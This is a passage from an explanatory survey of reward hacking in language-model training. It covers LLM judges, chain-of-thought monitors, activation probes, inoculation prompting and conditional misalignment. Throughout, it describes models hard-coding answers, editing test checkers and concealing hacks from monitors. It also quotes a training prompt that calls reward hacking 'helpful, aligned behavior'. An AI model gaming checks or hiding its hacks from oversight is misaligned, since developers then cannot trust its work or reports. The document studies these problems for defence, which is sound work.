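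The difference is large. With the benchmark's mix of hacks and benign trajectories, a judge that raised no false alarms would score 63% if it caught only about 35% of the hacks. On single trajectories, GPT-5.2 did worse than random guessing, which would score about 50%. A judge can score that low by flagging too few trajectories. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged a benign trajectory but missed most of the hacks. It also gained the most from comparison, 34 points with groups of ten.

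Comparing trajectories helps because a judge that sees only one has to rely on its own idea of normal work. Code that catches an error and silently carries on might be a hack or just poor engineering. If other agents in the group handle errors properly, the judge can compare the code with theirs. In a manual review of 34 trajectories per model, judges that reached correct verdicts often contrasted the agent's behaviour with a legitimate alternative, quoted the suspicious code and worked out its consequences, for instance that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values.

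Judges often reached wrong verdicts because they trusted the people and agents in the transcript. If the user accepted the solution, judges tended to accept it too. If the agent admitted that its code was inefficient, they took this as a sign of good faith. Even when they had better examples for comparison, judges often dismissed degenerate solutions as weak engineering.

The judges categorized hacks of form more accurately than hacks of meaning. Hacks of form change code in a recognizable way, such as editing a test or targeting particular test cases. Hacks of meaning, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool, depend on context, because the same line of code may be fine or not depending on where its data came from and what the task allowed. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for form and from 0 to 0.4 for meaning, while human reviewers did well on both. These scores measure whether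 the judge named the right category after flagging a hack, so they are only indirect evidence of how many hacks of each kind it would miss.

The judges also named hacks more accurately as the share of benign trajectories in the group rose from 25% to 90%, so comparison should work best in training while hacks are still rare. Adding more judges may not help much, because the three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time and presumably share many of their mistakes.

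Quan and colleagues reported newer scores for this collection in October 2026. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, reached an AUC of 0.716 on the 517 trajectories, judging each one on its own. Five other judges scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on these trajectories combined with 419 agent runs from a METR dataset. These results can't be compared directly with the 45% figure, because AUC ignores the threshold for flagging a hack. A judge that gives hacks higher scores than benign trajectories, but rarely scores them high enough to flag, will have a good AUC and a poor macro F1. Most of the newer judges were inexpensive models, so the results don't show what the strongest current models could do.

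### What the reasoning adds

A judge that reads the chain of thought may find a plan that isn't visible in the output. For example, a program that prints a stored answer could be a placeholder, but the model may have written in its reasoning that the tests check only that value. Later researchers usually cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) for the promise of this method and for what can go wrong when developers train against it.

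Reading the reasoning doesn't help every judge. Quan and colleagues gave judges the full transcript, the transcript without its reasoning, and the reasoning alone. The AUCs were as follows.

| Judge | Full transcript | Reasoning removed | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash got slightly worse without the reasoning, GPT-5 Nano didn't change, and the small Qwen3.5-4B improved, perhaps because the reasoning had distracted or misled it. Qwen3.5-4B judged a larger set of responses, so its scores can't be compared with those of the other models. The low scores in the last column probably understate the value of reasoning, because many responses in these datasets seem to have had no marked reasoning, which would have left the judge with only the task prompt to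 read.

Implicit hacks are a more basic problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares the reasoning in such cases to that of a defence attorney who builds a case for a conclusion already reached. It also describes evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in the prompt without a matching increase in how often they admit it.

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model reveals its reward hacking in its reasoning. The study added cues that pointed to a wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. During reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B was rewarded for giving the wrong answer on these questions. It soon followed the cues at least 99% of the time but stated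 this in its reasoning in only 11% of those cases.

undetected hacks = share of responses that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it)

That gives 0.99 × 0.89, or 88% of all responses.

### Training a model to admit its hacks

Turpin and colleagues tried to fix this before reinforcement learning began, with verbalization fine-tuning. They asked the model each question with and without a cue and looked for cases where the cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. Claude 4 Sonnet then edited the reasoning from the version without the cue to acknowledge the cue's influence and end with the cued answer. They fine-tuned the model on this edited reasoning, together with examples in which the cue had made no difference.

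The fine-tuning used two kinds of cue, and the main results are for five others. The share of cue-influenced answers in which the model admitted the influence rose from 8% to 43% after fine-tuning, and to 94% after reinforcement learning. Undetected hacks fell to 6% of responses. The model still followed the cues almost every time, so the method made the hacking visible without reducing it. Turpin and colleagues also trained another model to ignore the cues, but reinforcement learning undid that training, and 99% of that model's responses were then undetected hacks.

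The 94% is limited evidence of honesty, because a model that hacks on every cued question can reach 100% by confessing every time. A better test also checks whether the model stays silent when a cue has not influenced it. Turpin and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influenced answers where the model admits the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers where it doesn't claim any. Guessing gives 50%. The model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77% during it, then fell to 57% as it started confessing to almost everything. Its confessions also became vaguer, and it often said only that it had a hint.

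The method carried over, less strongly, to cues that reinforcement learning had not rewarded. In a separate run with three such cues, 15% of responses were undetected hacks, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning. But all the cues were fairly similar, and the judge that looked for confessions was told which cue each prompt contained, information a judge would not have in ordinary training.

These hacks were also easy enough for the model to carry out without any reasoning. Turpin and colleagues argue that the absence of a hack from the written reasoning is stronger evidence on complex tasks. If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, and that reasoning contains no hack, the model probably didn't hack. The leaked answers that Wang and colleagues disguised as calculations fit this argument, since the judge caught those hacks. But the argument only covers hacks that need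 written steps, and a hard task can still have an easy loophole, such as an answer included in the prompt.

By the same argument, training models to confess carries a risk. On a complex task, a model that has learned to discuss hacks in its reasoning may find exploits it would never have found otherwise.

Models also differ in how much their reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

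### Activation probes

As a language model writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and returns a score. The probe doesn't rely on what the model writes about its own behaviour.

A probe gives every token a score, and the developer has to combine them into one for the response. Jiang and colleagues did this as follows for Qwen3-8B:

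token score = w · (normalized activations from layers 18 and 24) + b

response score = average of the eight highest token scores

Training on labelled coding sessions sets the weights w and the constant b. Averaging only the highest scores matters because a hack may take up very little of a response. Suppose eight of a response's 600 tokens belong to a hack and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average over all tokens is −0.92, close to the −1 of an honest response, but the average of the top eight is 5.

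Jiang and colleagues compared this probe with other detectors on problems that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUC within each problem and the time each detector added.

| Detector | Model could edit the tests | Tests were read-only | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen3-8B) | 0.672 | 0.995 | 36 ms |
| Simple code features | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1 ms |
| Probe | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3 ms |
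| Honesty-question probe | 0.990 | 0.998 | 31 ms |
| Probes and code features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8 ms |

The honesty-question probe shows the model its finished files, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at the end of that answer. This works well but requires another run of the model. The judge was almost perfect when the model could only hard-code answers or find another way around the tests, but poor when it could edit the tests.

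The simple code features are 22 measurements of the final files, including whether the program contains values from the visible tests. They did surprisingly well, slightly outperforming the probe at detecting test editing. GPT-5.4 had access to some of the same measurements when it labelled the data, which may have favoured this detector. Still, a developer who knows to look for test editing may not need activations to catch it.

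A probe has a clearer advantage before the response is complete, because there are no finished files to measure. Three-quarters of the way through the model's final response, Jiang and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for the honesty question asked at the same point. A developer could in principle use the probe to stop a response before the model finished writing the hack.

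A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may have little to do with hacking in general. Quan and colleagues found this problem in a related kind of detector, a language model fine-tuned to answer yes or no. Their fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B reached an AUC of 0.997 on new examples from datasets it had trained on. When they held out one dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, and trained on the others, AUC on the held-out dataset fell from 0.869 before training to 0.729 after. On the 517 trajectories of the hack-detection benchmark, the same procedure raised AUC only from 0.716 to 0.742. A small probe might transfer better or worse than a fine-tuned model, but a high score on familiar data is weak evidence that either would detect a new loophole.

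A developer who doesn't know the loophole has no examples of it, so Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on datasets from outside the programming environment. The probe's accuracy fell as the monitored model changed in training.

Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of a commercial model don't normally have. A probe returns only a number, so anyone checking its flag has to find the hack without help, whereas a judge can quote the suspicious line.

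### From a score to a flag

A developer can set the threshold for a judge or probe by first choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. They then run the monitor on responses known to be honest and set the threshold so that only that share of them score above it.

Suppose a judge scores 400 honest responses from 0 to 10, and the developer will accept a false-positive rate of 5%, or 20 responses. If 28 responses score 7 or more and 12 score 8 or more, the developer has to set the threshold at 8, which gives a rate of 3%. The judge has too few possible scores to reach exactly 5%. With a probe that gives finer scores, the developer can reach 5% by setting the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The developer then runs the judge or probe on known hacks to find its recall at that threshold.

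The chosen rate holds only for responses like those in the validation set. Wong and colleagues found it hard to calibrate their judge accurately without examples from the environment it was monitoring, so they used some. However, a developer facing an unknown loophole might have no labelled examples.

Precision falls as hacks become rarer, and in training they may be very rare. Suppose that 1% of responses are hacks and that the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are hacks, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest responses. Its precision is:

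90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15.4%

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 16.8%, while lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to 47.6%. When hacks are rare, nearly all the flags come from the much larger group of honest responses, so a developer gains far more from reducing false positives than from catching the last few hacks.

A 1% rate of shortcuts is realistic. Most of Jiang and colleagues' sessions used prompts that told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. When they removed this encouragement from the version with read-only tests, about 1% of sessions contained shortcuts. Their combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the honesty-question probes caught 91–93%. If the combined detector performed as well on the prompt without encouragement, about half of its flags would be false.

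How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. In the example with 15% precision, penalising every flagged response would penalise more than five honest responses for each hack. But a developer who only wants to know whether the environment has a loophole can read a sample of the flagged responses. A random sample of twenty would have about a 96% chance of including at least one real hack, and one clear example may be enough to find and fix the flaw.

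## Inoculation prompting: asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting aims to produce a model that hacks on request but not by default. It leaves both the scorer and the hacks in place, so developers can use it when a scorer is hard to repair and a monitor may miss many of the hacks that exploit it.

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used small open-weight models and checked whether the models still learned the skills the data was meant to teach. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and looked more closely at why the method works. Tan suggested the name when the groups discovered they were testing the same idea.

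### The procedure in supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems x with solutions y, and many of the solutions just return the value that the visible test expects. Inoculation takes three steps.

1. Write an instruction that asks for the undesired behaviour and insert it into every training prompt, which turns x into x′. One of Wichers and colleagues' instructions begins "Your code should only work on the provided test case" and adds that it should fail on all other inputs.
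2. Fine-tune the model on the pairs (x′, y). The solutions stay exactly as they were.
3. Remove the instruction when the model goes into use. The developer may put a safety instruction in its place, such as a request for a general solution.

The developer has to know what kind of hack the data contains, but not which responses contain it, so the request will also appear above some honest solutions, where it doesn't fit. To check whether this does harm, Wichers and colleagues trained models on clean data with the request included. They found no significant loss of performance in any of their four settings, although one model became worse at following instructions in general.

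Tan and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, which sets up the conversation before the user's first message. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message because, in early experiments, this harmed the model's abilities less.

### Reinforcement learning and recontextualization

In reinforcement learning the model generates the responses it is trained on, so the developer also has to choose the prompt used to generate them. The simplest choice is to keep the request for the hack in the prompt both when the model generates a response and when it is trained on that response.

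*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt. It tells the model that it is in reinforcement learning and that some environments may have loopholes, and it describes hacks such as exiting the program before any test can fail. One version then says that the training run is partly a search for vulnerable environments and asks the model to hack whenever it can. It adds: "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

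A drawback of this approach is that the model will hack more during training, because it has been told to. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called recontextualization. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes it as having the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training the model on those answers under a prompt that permits it.

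| Method | Prompt while the model writes | Prompt in the training update | Prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation, supervised fine-tuning | None, as the responses already exist | Asks for the hack | Ordinary |
| Inoculation, reinforcement learning | Asks for the hack | Asks for the hack | Ordinary |
| Recontextualization | Discourages the hack | Permits the hack | Ordinary |

Recontextualization should produce fewer hacks, and the training prompt permits those that still occur. However, the update treats each response as an answer to a prompt the model did not see when writing it, and may be less reliable if the response would have been unlikely under that prompt. Wichers and colleagues proposed a similar version for future work, in which the model writes its responses under an ordinary prompt instead of a discouraging one.

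### Four experiments with fine-tuning

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on four datasets that each taught a useful skill alongside an unwanted behaviour. Only the programming dataset involves reward hacking in the strict sense, and the other three test whether the method works for unwanted behaviour in general.

| Data | Model | Bad habit in the data | Example of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
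| Python problems | Qwen2-7B base | Returning the value in the visible test | Pass the given test and fail on other inputs |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Telling users that they are right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
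| Reddit debates | Qwen2-7B base | Writing toxic replies | Write a very mean and disrespectful response |

The researchers compared inoculation with a method that trains on ordinary prompts and adds a safety instruction only when the model is in use. They repeated most of the training at least five times and averaged the results.

The Python problems came from MBPP, a collection of simple programming exercises. Each prompt included one test. Solutions that passed it and two hidden tests counted as correct, and those that passed only the visible test counted as hacks. Wichers and colleagues first trained the model only on hacks. All four inoculation prompts gave better results than the safety instruction, and two of them left the model writing more correct solutions than before training. Their explanation is that hacked solutions contain valid Python and answer the prompt in the right form,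 so the model can learn both from them without learning to hard-code. When half the data was honest, models trained with any of the four prompts did better than the original model. The result also held for Mixtral Instruct, a larger model already trained to follow instructions, though the improvement over the original model was slight.

In the restaurant data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, and even the worst inoculation prompt did much better than the safety instruction. The method also worked on a second version of the data, in which the pattern involved food and was harder for the model to detect.

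The arithmetic data had 1,000 examples in which a user proposes an answer and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the problem. The user was always right, so the model learned to agree. Most prompts stating that the user was right, or telling the model to act as if the user were, reduced how often it later confirmed wrong answers, usually with a small loss of arithmetic accuracy.

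Wichers and colleagues selected 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of five inoculation prompts made the model's replies less toxic than the safety instruction did. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, but this may only be because Claude, which rated them, gives polite arguments higher scores.

These models were small and are now old. Africa and Holmes ran three of the four tasks on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using stratified inoculation prompting. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes this method. The developer asks for the bad habit only in the prompts of examples that contain it, and mixes in clean examples whose prompts don't ask for it. The table shows how often the habit appeared under prompts that did not ask for it, first without inoculation and then with it.

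| Task | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded solutions | 96.3% → 4.9% | 98.5% → 5.3% | 87.1% → 5.7% |
| Wrong answers confirmed | 29.8% → 17.7% | Not applicable | 14.9% → 14.7% |
| Harassment score, out of 100 | 24.7 → 18.2 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 8.8 → 20.3 |

(Gemma did not learn to confirm wrong answers in the first place.)

Inoculation greatly reduced hard-coding, by a similar amount in all three models. The inoculated models wrote correct code for 60–67% of the problems. The clean examples may explain part of the drop in hard-coding, since they show the model what to do when nobody asks for a hack. The results on the other two tasks are much less encouraging. Inoculation had almost no effect on how often OLMo agreed with wrong answers, and OLMo's replies to Reddit posts were more hostile with inoculation than without it. Inoculation may therefore not work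 as well on other behaviours as it does on hard-coding.

### Why asking for a behaviour might prevent it

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the data. Suppose a solution contains a hard-coded value, and the model assigns that value's first token a probability of 2% under the ordinary prompt and 90% when the prompt asks for hard-coding (both numbers are invented). The training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and training pushes the token's score up in proportion to one minus that probability.

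ordinary prompt: loss = −ln 0.02 = 3.91, push = 0.98

prompt with the request: loss = −ln 0.90 = 0.11, push = 0.10

The solution is the same in both cases, but with the request in the prompt, training puts only about a tenth as much pressure on the model. Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change how it behaves everywhere.

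The researchers showed the effect most clearly with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with every answer rewritten in capitalized Spanish. Without inoculation, the model then answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish too. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Inoculating against Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, but this didn't happen when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

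Inoculation also worked when the habits appeared in different examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and added a request for Spanish only to the Spanish half. The model reliably answered in French afterwards.

If the explanation is right, a prompt should work when the model associates it with the behaviour, even if its words don't describe that behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers under the prompt "You are Bob." This suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. The prompt had no such effect before the model had learned about Bob. The prompt "You are Alice." suppressed capitals less well, for reasons that aren't clear.

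Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than requests for a hack. They were testing a rival explanation, in which the meaning of the request doesn't matter. If the model always sees some extra sentence in training, it may tie everything it learns to that sentence and show less of it once the sentence is gone. In the programming experiment, they told the model not to write C#, to use only lowercase letters or to follow a Python style guide. They used "Answer in English" in the arithmetic experiment, and a claim that reviews about shoe size have higher sentiment in the restaurant experiment.

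Tan and colleagues ran a stricter control with insecure code. In one prompt, they told the model that its code often contained a subtle error. A placebo prompt had almost the same wording but mentioned instead that users often asked for code. Only the prompt that mentioned the error worked.

These controls show that the rival explanation can't account for the whole effect, but it may still be partly right. Africa and Holmes cite work by Riché and Warncke (2026) that attributes some of inoculation's effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt says. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the same work found that a fixed prompt can make desired traits, as well as undesired ones, depend on that prompt. A developer would then lose some of the skill along with the hack. Mixing in clean examples under other prompts is meant to address this problem.

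Both explanations predict that the model can still produce the behaviour but does so less often by default. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some prompts bring it back.

### Stopping the hack or stopping its spread

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets caused some emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts greatly reduced it in every case.

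However, the models kept the narrow behaviour, and still wrote insecure code, hacked or professed odd tastes once the prompt was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described general malice rather than the specific habit. A developer who used a prompt like this on reward-hacking data could therefore get a model that is no longer broadly malicious but still hacks. To reduce the hacking itself, the developer would have to use a prompt that describes hacking, as Wichers and colleagues did.

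The same idea may explain an older finding that training on insecure code causes less emergent misalignment if the prompts say the user wants the code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues argue that the educational context is a kind of inoculation because it gives the model an innocent reason for writing the code.

### A mathematical sketch

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a simple formula. It can apply to any trait, including the hack rate. They assume that training is fully successful, so that with the request in the prompt the trait ends up at the level the training signal favours, T*. The change that training produces under that prompt is then T* minus the level that the request already produced before training. Some proportion of that change, k, carries over to prompts without the request:

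change without the request = k × (T* − level with the request before training)

If k is 1, the change carries over completely. If k is 0, whatever the model learns appears only when the request is present.

Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time before training, the training data would raise this to 95%, and k is 0.9. The formula gives these predictions for three requests.

| Hack rate with the request, before training | Change with the request | Change without it | Hack rate without it, after training |
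|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +90 points | +81 points | 86% |
| 50% | +45 points | +40.5 points | 45.5% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 5% |

A request that has no effect on the untrained model gives almost no protection. If the request already makes the model hack as much as the training data does, training adds no further hacking. If it makes the model hack even more than that, the hack rate would, by this formula, end up below where it started.

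The formula also applies to the desired skill, which the developer does want the model to learn. If the request already makes the model show the skill, training teaches it less. The ideal request therefore brings out the hack strongly without bringing out the skill. The skill is also harder to keep if k is well below 1, because less of what the model learns under the request carries over to normal use.

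Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of writing styles. They had GPT-4.1 mini write responses that were both playful and brief, then fine-tuned the same model on those responses with prompts that asked for brevity. The fine-tuned model was almost as playful as it would have been without inoculation, but it picked up almost none of the brevity. Inoculation worked less well when the responses were empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from becoming playful, but it also kept the model from becoming empathetic, because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

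A vague request for a hack could have the same problem. Telling the model to do whatever it takes to pass the tests may make it try harder to solve the task honestly as well as hack, and the formula predicts that it would then learn less of both. Asking for code that fails on other inputs avoids this, because no honest solution fits that description.

Across 32 combinations of training responses, request and trait, k was consistently close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes. This supports the formula for writing styles. However, GPT-4.1 mini also rated the styles, and none of the traits was a hack.

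### Choosing the words

The formula suggests that a developer can choose a prompt before any training by sampling the model's responses with each candidate request and picking the request that produces the most hacking. Wichers and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between how strongly each prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated.

| Experiment | Correlation |
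|---|---|
| Reward hacking, Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Toxic replies | 0.69 |
| Misleading pattern in reviews | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.57 means that how strongly the prompts bring out the behaviour accounts for about a third of the variation in how well they work. The correlation may be weaker among serious candidates, because the comparison included neutral and unrelated instructions that nobody would expect to work. The rule seems more useful for rejecting bad prompts than for finding the best one. In the arithmetic experiment, every prompt that failed to increase agreement before training also failed to inoculate, but three prompts that increased it a lot didn't inoculate very well.

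With Qwen2-7B base, the rule couldn't be used for reward hacking. None of the prompts made the untrained model hack, probably because a base model has learned to continue text and not to follow instructions. Yet the same prompts worked well as inoculation, while the formula predicts that they should have done no better than an instruction not to write C#. The model may have learned to follow instructions early in fine-tuning, so that the prompts began to elicit hacking only after the measurement. The formula compares the model before and after training and doesn't account for changes during it.

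Models that do follow instructions may refuse the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to elicit harmful advice from models before fine-tuning, and suggested refusal as a possible cause. The researchers had to try ten rewordings of one prompt and settled on asking the model to play a villainous advisor.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how well it works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked in the arithmetic experiment, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while prompts that mentioned only evil were somewhat less effective. Asking for a Reddit reply that would trigger a moderation system had no effect, but asking for a mean reply worked, and asking for a very mean one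 worked better.

Prompts can also suppress a different behaviour instead of the intended one. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop the arithmetic model agreeing with wrong answers by asking it to praise the user during training. The model then praised users less but agreed with wrong answers about as often or more. The prompt suppressed only the behaviour it described, even though praise and agreement always appeared together in the training data.

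A developer therefore needs a fairly accurate description of the hack before training starts, though it can leave out some details. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret string appeared in the user's message, and prevented most of the misbehaviour with a prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without saying which one. But a prompt that mentioned malice and no trigger was ineffective. If nobody has found the loopholes in a new environment, the developer has to guess what they are or write a broad request like the one in *Shallow Beliefs*.

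Wichers and colleagues also warn that the protection may weaken over long training, because inoculation seemed to work less well with more training steps in early experiments on the programming and Reddit data. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the request, and suggest mixing in data that maintains the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

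Both of the original papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model can find new hacks and get better at them. Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation in the number game where the model can edit the file that checks its answer. They added a few sentences to each training prompt saying that the environment had a loophole and that the model could make the checking function always return "True".

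Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included these sentences. Hacking almost disappeared once the researchers removed them. Both models had already been fine-tuned on the contaminated o4-mini solutions, so inoculation can work even on a model that is primed to hack.

The drawback was that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became worse at the actual game. Its true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered. A likely reason is that when all the rollouts for a problem successfully rewrite the test, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about arithmetic from that problem. A request that makes the model hack nearly every time therefore removes most of its opportunities to learn the task, along with the pressure to hack by default.

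Forbidding the hack did not avoid this drawback. When the researchers told the model not to modify the test, hacking also fell, but the true reward stabilized near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data preserved the skill best, with a true reward of about 0.78, and subtracting reward for hacks during training also did better than inoculation. However, filtering is not always possible, and here it relied on being able to check every solution exactly.

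The number game is also an easy case for inoculation because it has few loopholes and the prompt described the main one precisely. Wong and colleagues found that inoculation gave only partial protection in their programming environment.

### Making the remaining hacks easier to detect

A model that hacks less often may still be harder to supervise if its remaining hacks are better hidden. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, researchers measured both the number of hacks and how many of them a monitor could catch. They gave the model 164 programming problems with deliberately wrong visible tests, so any solution that passed them was a hack. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, read the model's reasoning and tried to spot the hacks.

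They collected about 5,000 responses without encouraging the model to hack, and kept 130 hacks that the monitor missed and a stronger model rated well concealed. They then fine-tuned the model on these hacks, either with no added prompt or with one of three inoculation prompts. The last column below is the hack rate multiplied by the share of hacks the monitor missed.

| Training | Hack rate | Hacks caught | Undetected hacks, as a share of all responses |
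|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.7% | 49.7% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning without inoculation | 5.4% | 33.6% | 3.6% |
| Request to hard-code | 3.1% | 40.2% | 1.9% |
| Request not to mention inconsistencies | 5.6% | 59.3% | 2.3% |
| Request to pass the tests without comment | 4.2% | 49.4% | 2.1% |

The inoculation prompt that asked for hard-coding gave the lowest hack rate, reducing it from 5.4% to 3.1%. The prompt that asked the model not to mention inconsistencies gave the highest detection rate, raising the share of hacks caught from 33.6% to 59.3%, but barely changed the hack rate. No single prompt achieved both improvements. As expected from the mechanism, each of these two prompts mainly suppressed the behaviour it requested, which was hacking for the first and concealment for the second. All three prompts reduced undetected hacks compared with plain fine-tuning.

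The hack counts are small, however. If the model answered each problem once in each of the four test configurations, a hack rate of 5.4% is about 35 hacks and 3.1% is about 20, so a few responses could change the detection rates considerably. In a second run with 233 hacks that were less carefully concealed, fine-tuning without inoculation lowered the hack rate to 3.4%, below the original model's, and the request to hard-code lowered it to 2.2%. So some of the differences between rows may come from the choice of training examples rather than the prompts.

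### Use in Claude models

Developers have already used inoculation on commercial models. Africa and Holmes cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) for its use against reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Citing Anthropic's risk reports, they also say the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against misaligned generalization in Claude Mythos Preview.

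The stated purpose of inoculation for Mythos Preview is to stop bad behaviour learned in training from spreading. This is closer to Tan and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment than to Wichers and colleagues' attempts to stop the hack itself. Neither use shows how much difference inoculation made, because measuring that would require training a comparable model without it.

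## What inoculation leaves in the model

A low hack rate after inoculation may mean that the model barely learned to hack, or that it learned to hack only when a prompt resembles the training prompts. In the second case, tests with ordinary prompts would miss the habit.

Fine-tuning can reduce the training loss by changing the model's behaviour everywhere, or by teaching it a rule that applies only when the prompt has certain features. *Conditional misalignment* takes its title from the second possibility. An inoculation prompt appears above every training example, so the model can easily learn a rule that depends on it. Inoculation reduces the general change, but it does nothing to stop the model learning the rule.

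When Tan and colleagues introduced inoculation prompting, they saw signs that it can leave misaligned behaviour in the model. Their inoculated models gave broadly misaligned answers again under several system prompts, including one that described the opposite of what the model had learned to do.

### Behaviour with and without a cue

*Conditional misalignment* first repeated Tan and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-4.1 learns from insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The researchers trained eight such models and asked each one eight open questions, 100 times per question, under a range of system prompts. Up to 31% of answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt. Some of the prompts that brought misalignment back were harmless and did not resemble the training prompt. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not misbehave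 under those harmless prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the misalignment.

The second dataset mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. Those 90 questions all include the same unusual formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation gives its name as Hitler 31% of the time when that instruction is present. The researchers trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about role play, and excluded one in which inoculation failed. The other nine almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. The same prompt reduced the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so the inoculated models must have learned to respond to it this way during training.

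Prompts similar to the inoculation prompt also brought the persona back, and so did some prompts that forbade what the inoculation prompt asked for. The results varied widely between models trained the same way. Under one similar prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. That prompt is weaker evidence, though, because it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation.

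A second inoculation prompt, worded differently, removed the persona completely in ordinary use. The cue that restored the persona was also much narrower, limited to the prompt itself and close paraphrases. Two prompts are too few to show which result is typical.

Conditional misalignment also appeared in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, a context Tan and colleagues had treated as a kind of inoculation. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions had a similar educational framing, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

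### Conditions closer to reinforcement learning

In all these experiments the model learned from another source's responses (off-policy training), and those responses contained no reasoning. In reinforcement learning the model usually learns from its own responses (on-policy training), and a reasoning model also writes a chain of thought. *Conditional misalignment* tested both differences, but only with supervised fine-tuning.

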